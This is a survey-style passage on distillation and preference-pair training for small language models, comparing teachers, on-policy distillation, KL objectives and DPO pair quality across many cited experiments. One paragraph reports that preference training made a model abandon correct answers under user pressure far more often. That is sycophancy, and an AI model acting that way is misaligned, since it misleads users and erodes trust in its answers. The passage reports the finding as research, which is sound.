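Some experiments change the teacher model, or how it teaches, to find out what a student learns from it, rather than choosing among finished examples from a fixed teacher.

### Imitating ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-2 and LLaMA base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, mostly conversations that users had posted online. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

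On tests with fixed answers, however, the students did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. These tests were MMLU, the coding test HumanEval, and Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia. Training on more ChatGPT text did not improve the scores, but using a larger base model did.

What had impressed the raters was style.

| Measure | Base LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
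|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, so it is a rough ceiling. In one example, a student model explained the difference between two reinforcement learning methods with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong. The students also picked up ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text.

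Imitating a single skill worked better. The researchers had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short factual questions with answers, in the style of Natural Questions. Training on these raised the 13B model's score on Natural Questions from 20 to 27, close to ChatGPT's 31, while training on the broad conversations lowered it to 15. However, the test counts only exact matches, so some of the gain may come from learning to answer in a few words, and some of the drop from learning to chat, rather than from any change in knowledge.

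GLAN's data fits the same pattern, as it helped Mistral 7B far more with maths and coding than with MMLU. Gudibande and colleagues' largest dataset was also small by later standards, with less than a third as many tokens as Tülu 3's.

### The same prompts with different teachers

In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had 20 models answer the same 100,000 prompts, then trained five base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on each set of answers. They averaged each student's length-corrected AlpacaEval score with its score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests.

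Larger models were often worse teachers than smaller ones from the same family. Gemma 2 9B was a better teacher than Gemma 2 27B for almost every student, and Llama 3.1 70B was better than Llama 3.1 405B. Size did not always hurt, though, as Qwen2.5 72B was one of the two best teachers overall. Students also tended to do better with a teacher from their own family.

In a separate test with a 4B student, GPT-4 was the worst of seven teachers. The student averaged 5.7 when trained on GPT-4's answers and 16.2 when trained on Qwen2.5 72B's. Xu and colleagues suspect that the judges disliked GPT-4's shorter answers. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also came last on length-corrected AlpacaEval. The choice of teacher mattered far more than the choice among one teacher's answers. When Gemma 2 9B wrote five answers to each prompt, the same student scored 13.9 when trained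 on the best ones and 12.0 when trained on the worst.

Since trying every teacher is expensive, the paper proposes a score that predicts the ranking without training. The compatibility-adjusted reward of a dataset *D* for a student with parameters θ is

$$\text{CAR}(D,\theta) = \frac{r(D)}{1 + \beta\, L(D,\theta)}$$

where *r* is the average score from a reward model, *L* is the average loss of the responses under the student before training, and β, set to 3, determines how much that loss counts. Suppose one teacher's answers have a reward of 8 and a loss of 1.0, and another's have a reward of 7 and a loss of 0.7. The scores are 8/4 = 2.00 and 7/3.1 = 2.26, so the second teacher ranks higher despite its lower reward.

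Averaged over the five students, the score's rank correlation with the results was 0.889. The best reward model alone reached 0.871, so a developer could use it instead and lose little accuracy. One student, Qwen2.5 3B, accounted for 71% of the difference. The experiment is therefore good evidence that teacher size is a poor guide, but weaker evidence that compatibility is the reason.

In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) ran a similar comparison with real users' prompts. They collected answers from more than 50 open models to over a million conversations, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 250,000 conversations from each of six teachers.

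| Teacher | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | MT-Bench | IFEval (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.0 | 6.86 | 37 | 30 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini (52B) | 25.1 | 6.05 | 26 | 29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9 | 6.23 | 34 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.1 | 6.26 | 38 | 33 |
| Qwen2 7B | 17.3 | 6.03 | 29 | 30 |
| Command R+ (104B) | 13.4 | 6.05 | 28 | 32 |

The choice of teacher tripled the AlpacaEval score but changed the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by only four points. The students' style closely matched their teachers'. In 80 MT-Bench answers, Qwen2.5 72B used bold type 741 times and its student 808 times, while Llama 3.3 70B used it 406 times and its student 331 times. Skills carried over less predictably. The better of these two teachers produced the better student on only three of six benchmarks, the result expected by chance, although six comparisons are too few to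 be conclusive.

Mixing several teachers' answers brought no benefit, and the resulting student scored about the average of students trained on each teacher separately. Average scores rose for most teachers as Feuer and Hegde increased the training data from 100,000 to 500,000 conversations, but the gains tapered off quickly with the original answers, which came mainly from GPT-3.5. In this experiment, the quality of the teacher affected how much the extra data helped.

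They also combined 246,750 of the Qwen2.5 72B conversations with about 120,000 knowledge and algebra examples. Llama 3.1 8B did better on average after training on this mixture than on Tülu 3's, which is about two and a half times as large. The added examples prepare a student for some of the tests, so we can't attribute all of the gain to the teacher.

### Long reasoning and small students

Reasoning models write long solutions in which they question and correct themselves. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether small students learn from such text. Using 7,500 maths problems, they compared long solutions by QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, with short ones by Qwen2.5 32B. A second experiment compared solutions by Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen2.5 3B. The figures are averages over five maths tests.

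| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |

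Every student up to 3B did better with short solutions, while the 7B and 8B students did better with long ones. The abstract also uses 3B as the cutoff for benefiting from larger teachers, but both 3B students did slightly better with the 72B teacher. Some of the gaps depend heavily on a few questions. One of the five tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, and two of them account for over 40% of the 3.1-point gap between long and short solutions for Qwen2.5 3B.

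Training on a mixture of one long solution to four short ones worked better than training on either type alone, with scores of 45.9 for Qwen2.5 3B and 35.1 for Llama 3.2 3B. Li and colleagues also found that a 1.5B model specialised in maths had much less trouble with long solutions than a general model of the same size. They suspect that limited knowledge of the subject is part of the reason small models struggle.

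In *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation, that the text is too unlike what the student would write. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on three sets of solutions to the same maths problems, each 2 million tokens long: full reasoning by the large model DeepSeek-R1, only R1's final write-up, and the student's own solutions that had passed a check. The closer the text was to the student's own writing, the better the student did at maths and the less coding ability it lost.

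*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites findings that small students degrade sharply when trained on even a little long-reasoning data and do not always gain from the strongest teacher.

### Letting the student guide the teacher

If the right data depends on the student, the student's current weaknesses can determine what the teacher writes next. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, tested this as a loop:

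1. The student answers the questions in a seed dataset.
2. A scoring rule selects 1,000 of them, usually the ones the student finds hardest.
3. The teacher, normally GPT-4o, writes a new question modelled on each selected one and answers it.
4. The new examples join those from earlier rounds, and the student trains on all of them, starting again from its original parameters.
5. The updated student answers the seed questions again, and the next round begins.

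The simplest rule selects questions where the student assigns a low probability to its own answer, a sign of uncertainty. This rule did at least as well as having GPT-4o grade the student's answers, and often better, and it cost much less. The loop works because new questions resemble the seed questions used to prompt them, so hard seeds produce hard questions.

With the same number of generated examples, the loop produced better students than a single dataset made in advance. The experiments covered four students of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each on its own maths or logic puzzle task, and did not test open-ended chat. The comparison also leaves out the compute used for retraining. If each of ten rounds adds 1,000 examples and the student is retrained on all the examples so far, one pass per round adds up to 55,000 examples, compared with 10,000 for the single dataset. The loop therefore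 makes most sense when the teacher's answers are expensive and the student is cheap to train.

### How on-policy distillation works

Even in this loop, the student trains on the teacher's text but must later continue its own, mistakes included.

Suppose the student makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each token. If it always recovers immediately, a 100-token answer contains 0.1 wrong tokens on average. If it never recovers, because it saw no flawed answers in training, every token after the first mistake is also wrong, and the average is 4.9. For a 200-token answer, the averages are 0.2 and 18.8, so doubling the length doubles the errors when the student recovers and nearly quadruples them when it doesn't. Lambert gives the general result from research on imitation learning but treats it as an analogy for language models, whose training compares probabilities instead of counting mistakes.

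On-policy distillation has the student write the answer and the teacher score every token of it. The score comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and depends on their order. For the next token *v*, the two versions are

$$\text{Forward: } D(\pi_{\text{teacher}} \| \pi_\theta) = \sum_v \pi_{\text{teacher}}(v) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}$$

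$$\text{Reverse: } D(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\text{teacher}}) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(v)}$$

SFT on text sampled from the teacher minimises the forward KL divergence, because its expected loss equals that divergence plus a term that depends only on the teacher.

Suppose the student is answering the request for a dinner that keeps without a refrigerator and has written "Lentil stew with". To keep the sums short, we assume that only two tokens can follow, "chickpeas" and "paneer", and that the teacher assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

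| Student's probabilities for "chickpeas" and "paneer" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.511 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.367 | 0.100 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The student in the second row has almost stopped writing "paneer". Forward KL penalises it about as much as it penalises the student that guesses evenly, because the teacher still writes "paneer" a tenth of the time. Reverse KL penalises it far less, because it weights each token by how often the student writes that token. A small student can't reproduce everything a large teacher might write. Reverse KL lets it concentrate on the teacher's most likely answers, which makes its output somewhat less varied.

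In practice, developers do not need to sum over the whole vocabulary. They use the token that the student actually wrote:

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training makes tokens with a positive *A<sub>t</sub>* more likely and tokens with a negative *A<sub>t</sub>* less likely. For the student that guesses evenly, "chickpeas" gets log(0.9/0.5) = +0.588 and "paneer" gets log(0.1/0.5) = −1.609. The average is −0.511, the negative of the reverse KL.

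Suppose this student writes the two tokens "paneer cubes", and that after "paneer" both models give "cubes" a probability of 0.8. The signals are −1.609 and 0, so training discourages "paneer" and leaves "cubes" alone. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, shows the same effect in a real answer. A 4B student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic. The tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning received the heaviest penalties, while the wrong final answer received none because it followed predictably from the earlier tokens.

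The source of the training text and the direction of the KL divergence are separate choices. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) tried forward KL, reverse KL and blends of the two on student-written text, and found that the best choice depended on the task. Their students were T5 models of 77 to 800 million parameters, with a teacher of about 3 billion. On summarisation, translation and arithmetic, training on student-written text (on-policy training) improved the students 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as earlier distillation methods did.

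Comparing probabilities token by token requires both models to use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If the student has a single token for "chickpeas" and the teacher splits it into "chick" and "peas", their probabilities refer to different pieces of text. *SimCT* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to remove this requirement by converting both models' predictions into a common form. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) groups tokens into the smallest chunks that begin and end at the same place for both models, and *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) converts the teacher's predictions into the student's tokens wherever the boundaries line up.

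### Results at small sizes

Thinking Machines Lab trained the Qwen3 8B base model on 400,000 reasoning examples, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts then raised the score to 70%. By extrapolation, SFT would have needed about 2 million examples and 9 to 30 times as much computation to reach the same score. In the Qwen team's own figures, which the lab's post reproduces, the score was 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning and 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation.

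In a second experiment, closer to chat, fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data raised its score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36% but lowered its IFEval score from 85% to 79%. The researchers then trained the fine-tuned model on general chat prompts, with the original Qwen3 8B as its teacher. IFEval recovered to 83%, and the document score rose to 41%. Ordinary SFT could not have achieved this recovery so easily, since even SFT on a model's own answers lowered its IFEval score.

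As with fixed datasets, the strongest teacher is not always the best. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the highest-scoring teacher was the least effective. Another weakness, specific to token-level distillation, is that the teacher corrects one token at a time and never shows the student how to finish a repaired answer. *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead has the teacher write a whole step from the point the student has reached. This raised success on ALFWorld's household tasks by 13.4 points over the token-level method.

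The most direct challenge to generating fresh student answers during training came in October 2026, in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected one answer per prompt from the student before training, had the teacher score these answers once, and reused them throughout. On competition maths, this fixed set gave better results than fresh answers for 14 of 17 student-teacher pairs and cut training time by a factor of up to 11.4.

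For Qwen3 1.7B with a 4B teacher, the average score rose from 9.0 to 39.8 with the fixed set and to 26.2 with fresh answers. That gap overstates the fixed set's advantage, because the fresh answers were allowed to be four times as long. With the same limit for both, the fixed set led by 9.5 points. Zhao and colleagues explain that the student's fresh answers tend to grow longer during training and drift away from anything the teacher would write, which makes the teacher's scores less useful. Fresh answers were worthwhile mainly when the two models already agreed closely on which tokens might come next.

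Replacing the student's answers with the teacher's made results worse, so a fixed dataset has to include the student's own answers.

Self-distillation uses the same model as teacher and student, but the teacher also sees a worked example or a hint. The student learns to give the better answer without that help. This depends on the model using the example well, and small models often don't. When Koh and colleagues had small models rewrite worked examples in their own words, accuracy averaged only 60%, and 8.2% of the rewrites left out the reasoning.

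Their alternative, synthetic self-distillation, uses a slightly larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5 7B or 14B, to rewrite each worked example. A program discards rewrites whose final answer has changed, and the student trains on the rest with ordinary SFT. The table averages results for Qwen2.5 students of 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B on science, tool use and medicine, and on 14 tests of abilities they already had. Ranges cover the two larger models.

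| Training | New tasks | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 42.8 |
| SFT on the original examples | 52.2 | 40.5 |
| Self-distillation | 44.1 | 41.3 |
| On-policy distillation from the larger model | 39.5–47.1 | 40.1–40.3 |
| Off-policy distillation from the larger model | 47.9–50.7 | 43.0 |
| Synthetic self-distillation | 56.4 | 41.7–41.8 |

Synthetic self-distillation taught new tasks best, but off-policy distillation preserved earlier abilities slightly better. Both methods use fixed datasets and did better than on-policy distillation at these model sizes.

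### When a fixed dataset is the practical choice

A fixed dataset of teacher-written answers is often the only option when the teacher is a commercial model that returns text without token probabilities. It is also the simpler option when teacher and student use different tokenizers.

It suits a base model too. On-policy methods need a student that can already write passable answers, which is why Agarwal and colleagues started from students that had been through SFT. When Zhao and colleagues tried a base student, its initial answers were too weak for their fixed-set method, which did worse than sampling fresh answers. On-policy training also provides little useful signal when the student lacks the relevant knowledge, because the student almost never writes the tokens that the teacher would reward.

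Text that the teacher has already written can go through every filter before training begins, and several students can share it. Sharing makes the compute savings from on-policy distillation smaller. Thinking Machines Lab estimated a ninefold saving if the SFT data already exists, and a thirtyfold saving if the compute the teacher uses to write it is included. The ninefold figure is the relevant one for a developer training several small models on one public dataset.

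The method Zhao and colleagues tested is a reasonable next step if the student can already follow instructions and shares a tokenizer with an open teacher. The student generates one answer per prompt, the teacher processes each answer once, and the developer can still inspect the resulting file. Their tests covered maths and some coding, so the method's value for general chat has not yet been shown.

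## Experiments that change the preference pairs

Preference pairs vary in how good the chosen response is and how much worse the rejected one is. Two studies from 2025 disagree about which matters more. Geng and colleagues argue that the quality gap drives learning, so a student model can improve from two poor responses as long as one is better. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen response matters most. The answer affects cost because two small models can cheaply generate pairs with a quality gap, while very good chosen responses usually require a strong teacher.

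### Learning from weak responses

Geng and colleagues began with UltraFeedback and removed every response from a model ranked near or above Llama 3.2 3B Instruct in Chatbot Arena. They then trained two Llama chat models on the remaining data, either with SFT on the chosen responses or with DPO on the pairs. The figures are averages over eight benchmarks.

| Student | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
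|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT trained the students to imitate answers that were worse than their own. DPO on the same answers helped slightly because it trains on the difference between the two answers in each pair.

The bold-heading experiment with Llama 3.2 3B isolates this effect, because every response in the pairs had fewer headings than the student already wrote.

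| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with three | 4.4 |
| DPO, three over two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two over three (reversed) | 1.1 |
| DPO, three over three (no gap) | 6.1 |

The two controls rule out the possibility that DPO adds headings regardless of the data. But a model can keep adding headings indefinitely, whereas accuracy has an upper limit, so the size of this jump is weak evidence about ordinary quality.

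The effect was much smaller when the paired answers had a real difference in quality. Training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2, and SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7.

The full-scale test started from Tülu 3 8B after SFT and used Tülu 3's preference prompts. The averages cover 11 benchmarks.

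| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | 63.0 |

GPT-4o rated the chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 3B at 3.98 out of 5 on average, and those in Tülu 3's data at 4.44. The student trained on the Qwen data still matched the one trained on Tülu 3's data, scoring 0.4 points higher overall. Almost all of that lead comes from AlpacaEval 2, and both averaged 66.1 on the other ten benchmarks. The same Qwen pairing also matched the original preference data when used to train a different model, OLMo 2 7B (55.0 against 54.8).

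Geng and colleagues paired seven Qwen 2.5 models in all 21 possible ways to find out how large the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses needs to be. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairs that preferred the 1.5B model's responses to the 0.5B model's helped less than expected from their gap, probably because the 1.5B model was much weaker than the student (it scored 45.8, and the student 57.2). Chosen responses from models stronger than the student added little over those from a model about as good as the student.

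Two pairings made the student worse: 72B responses preferred over 32B responses, and 72B over 14B. Both responses in a pair became less probable during training, as in the likelihood displacement described by Razin and colleagues. The researchers suspect that this does the most harm when both responses are far better than the student's own, because training then discourages good answers.

### Varying the chosen and rejected responses separately

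Pan and colleagues also started from Tülu 3 8B after SFT. They collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and 4,603 Open Assistant prompts, and ranked each prompt's responses with a reward model. They then kept one side of each preference pair fixed and changed the other. These are the UltraFeedback results, with AlpacaEval 2 scores corrected for length.

| Chosen over rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
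|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Low over worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| High over worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Best over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best over high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best quality added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst added only 2.9. On IFEval and GSM8K, changing the rejected response made slightly more difference (1.4 points on each) than changing the chosen response (0.9 on IFEval and 1.1 on GSM8K). The large advantage of improving the chosen response is therefore mostly limited to chat scores.

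The comparison also can't separate the effect of a better chosen response from that of a wider gap, because improving the chosen response while keeping the same rejected one changes both. To address this, Pan and colleagues built six more datasets from UltraFeedback. The scores come from the reward model, and a score closer to zero is better.

| Chosen score | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
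| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

With identical chosen responses, a wider gap added 1.4 points in one case and 0.8 in the other. With gaps of similar size, better chosen responses added 8.7 points (rows one and five) and 7.1 points (rows four and six). This is good evidence that, within this range, the quality of the chosen response affects AlpacaEval 2 scores more than the size of the gap does.

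In another experiment, they kept the best chosen responses and had the student write the rejected ones as it trained. This scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, almost the same as the 35.8 from SFT on the chosen responses alone. When the chosen responses are much better than the student's own, imitating them evidently provides most of the benefit.

### Do the two findings conflict?

The two studies' findings on the gap are more consistent than their titles suggest. If gains level off beyond a certain gap, and all the gaps that Pan and colleagues tested were beyond it, widening them further should do little. But the studies measured gaps on different scales, so the 0.55 threshold can't be converted from one to the other.

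The results for SFT also fit together. SFT hurt when the chosen responses were worse than the student's and helped when they were better.

The findings on the quality of chosen responses are harder to reconcile. Geng and colleagues found that quality matters up to the student's level and hardly at all beyond it. Many of the weaker chosen responses in the other study may have been below that level, since UltraFeedback includes answers from models as weak as Alpaca 7B. The Open Assistant results support this explanation, because training on low-over-worst pairs cut IFEval from 74.3 to 66.5. Scoring the student's own answers with the same reward model would test it directly.

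The choice of measure probably accounts for some of the remaining difference. An average over 11 benchmarks dilutes a large change on AlpacaEval 2. Geng and colleagues also reported only the best result among each chosen model's possible partners, which would hide some variation. A reward model may favour the same style as AlpacaEval's judge, which would make the responses it ranks best look especially useful on that test.

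Chosen responses should probably be at least as good as the student's own and clearly better than the rejected ones. Making them even better may still raise chat scores, but the evidence that it improves other skills is weaker.

### When one pair of models writes everything

The cheapest version of delta learning did worse than judge-ranked data in a later test. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi et al., October 2026) started from the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models. It kept the prompts but replaced the answers with those of one larger and one smaller model, always marking the larger model's answer as chosen. OLMo 2 1B gained 4.8 points on average from the original data but lost 0.1 with the replacements, averaged over several pairs of models. Six other student models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters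 also did better with the original data.

The proposed cause is that a student can learn the larger model's habits instead of what makes its answers better, which is a known weakness of the size rule. Qwen3 4B gave a longer answer than Qwen3 0.6B in 82% of pairs, while the chosen answer was longer in only 55% of the judged pairs.

Length isn't the only such habit, because pairs of OLMo 2 models whose answers barely differed in length also gave poor results. On school maths prompts, a simple classifier that used only formatting, such as bold type and hash marks, ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another.

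Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models, still without a judge, and used benchmark scores to decide which models were stronger. The added variety raised the average gain from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2 1.5B and from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma 2 2B, but did not improve it for Mistral 7B. All of these gains were well below those from the judged data.

The new experiments used different students and different pairs of models, so they don't refute the earlier result. They also left out AlpacaEval 2, which accounted for over a third of Tülu 3's gain from the Qwen pairs. That omission can't fully explain the difference in results, because the Qwen pairs also raised Tülu 3's MATH score from 31.2 to 42.6. Some of the new chosen answers came from models far stronger than a 1B student, and delta learning had already failed once under that condition.

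In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B reasoning model with DPO on pairs of maths solutions, using a 7B model's solutions as chosen and a 3B model's as rejected, without checking them for correctness. This worked about as well as DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, while SFT on the 7B model's solutions made the model worse.

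They also varied whether the two solutions in a pair were correct. The student's maths score rose from about 71.1 before training to between 71.9 and 73.0 after it, even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one right. The score rose most when the chosen solution was right and the rejected one wrong. The student apparently learned more from the reasoning in the solutions than from whether the final answers were right.

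In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), by contrast, training Qwen3 8B to prefer one 7B model's answers over a 3B model's lowered its score on a test of multi-step questions by 1.3 points. Model size was also a less reliable label for reasoning tasks than for agent tasks. Among pairs where only one answer matched the reference, the larger model was right about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks and 85–89% of the time on agent tasks.

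A fixed pairing can also transmit unintended behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) reports results from training OLMo 3 7B on pairs with Qwen3 32B responses as chosen and Qwen3 0.6B responses as rejected. After training, the model gave up correct answers under pressure 35% of the time, up from 12%. Reversing the labels cut the rate to 0.6%.

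### On-policy and off-policy responses

Whether a student should write its own pairs depends partly on how good its answers already are. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), pairs written by Qwen2.5 72B worked better than on-policy pairs for a Mistral base model, but on-policy pairs were better for Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, which had already learned to follow instructions. A weak student seems to gain more from better answers than it loses from their unfamiliar style.

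*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that on-policy pairs help mainly on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths, and make little difference to open-ended writing. It recommends mixing on-policy and off-policy pairs.

*CroCo* (2026) tested preference training across languages. EuroLLM 9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own responses. When trained on pairs written by a 3B model, it gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. The paper attributes the difference to which model wrote the data, not to the quality of the data. But the 3B model is smaller, so the quality of its responses may also have differed.

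A small amount of on-policy data may be enough. Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% on-policy pairs, in which the student had written the rejected response. When the chosen responses were strong, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, although the TruthfulQA score fell from 58.6 to 56.7. When the chosen responses were weak, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose only from 25.8 to 27.7. Raising the share of on-policy pairs to 20% brought no further benefit.

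Off-policy pairs are particularly risky for very small students. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) compared DPO with SFT on a teacher's correct maths solutions. DPO was at least as good for most students, but it left Gemma 2 2B near its starting score and, with one of two teachers, did worse than SFT for LFM2.5 1.2B. Before training, these two students had assigned the lowest probabilities to the chosen solutions. Running SFT before DPO helped, which fits Rafailov and colleagues' advice to fine-tune on the chosen responses first. Developers can check for the problem with little compute by measuring how probable the chosen responses are under the student.

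### The number of pairs

Few experiments vary only the number of pairs, and those that do mostly cover narrow skills. *Focused-DPO* (2025) used a variant of DPO to train Qwen2.5 Coder 7B on pairs the model had generated itself.

| Pairs | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 71.4 |
| 2,500 | 84.7 | 71.9 |
| 5,000 | 87.8 | 76.1 |
| 10,000 | 87.8 | 75.6 |

Most of the improvement appeared between 2,500 and 5,000 pairs, and doubling the data again added nothing. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), which trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist misleading arguments, also found diminishing returns as the training data increased from 20% to 100% of the full set.

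Larger quality gaps within preference pairs can partly make up for having fewer pairs. Lee and colleagues had a judge rate the reasoning in each solution and kept the 5,000 pairs whose ratings differed most. Training on these matched or beat training on the full set of 16,500, most consistently when the judge rated how well each step followed from the previous one. As with instruction data, matching the full set doesn't by itself show that the selection mattered.

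Extra pairs may also add little when they reuse the same prompts. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), a model learning to write sonnets gained nothing over SFT from 325 pairs built on only 65 prompts. Sets of 97 and 65 pairs brought gains of 0.19 and 0.28 points on a measure of text overlap. Those differences are too small to show that fewer pairs work better, but they offer no evidence that generating more rejected answers to a handful of prompts helps much.

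### Difficult pairs

Some pairs are consistently harder to learn than others. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that students of 2 to 9 billion parameters learned to order 300 test pairs in much the same sequence, even when their training data differed. They then developed a method for removing the hardest pairs:

1. Split the data in half at random and train a separate model on each half with DPO.
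2. Use each model to calculate the DPO loss on the half it hasn't seen.
3. Repeat with two more random splits and average each pair's three losses.
4. Train the final student on the pairs with the lowest losses.

Keeping the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9–16% over ordinary DPO. The six scoring models need about as much training as three runs on the full dataset, so the method is more worthwhile when the scores can be reused for several student models.

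Larger student models could use more of the difficult pairs. In tests with Qwen 2.5 on a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, the best share to keep was 64% for the 3B model and 81% for the 14B model. These percentages come from curves fitted to a reward model's scores, so the direction is more reliable than the exact figures.

Gao and colleagues argue that the hard pairs aren't simply mislabelled, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help. That test rules out only a high error rate, because if 30% of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would leave 70% wrong.

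Other work defines difficult pairs as those with a small gap between the judge's scores. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three groups by score gap and trained on 5,000 pairs from each. Training on the pairs with the smallest gaps was slower and gave worse results. But the paper advises against discarding those pairs, citing evidence that removing them can harm performance on trustworthiness tests.

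Very easy pairs also cause problems. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, best-over-worst pairs produced disappointing student models despite having the lowest training loss of the six pairings. A low DPO loss is therefore not a reliable sign of good preference data.

### Wrong labels

In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (October 2026), Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu measured how label errors affect a small model. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs after reversing a random share of the labels. They used a reward model to compare each trained model's answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unaltered labels, with a score of 50 meaning equal quality.

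| Method | No labels reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Correction for a known error rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability weights | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The last method gives each pair a weight *w* between 0 and 1. If the student puts the probability that the label is right at *p*, the loss uses

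$$P(\text{label}) = w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)$$

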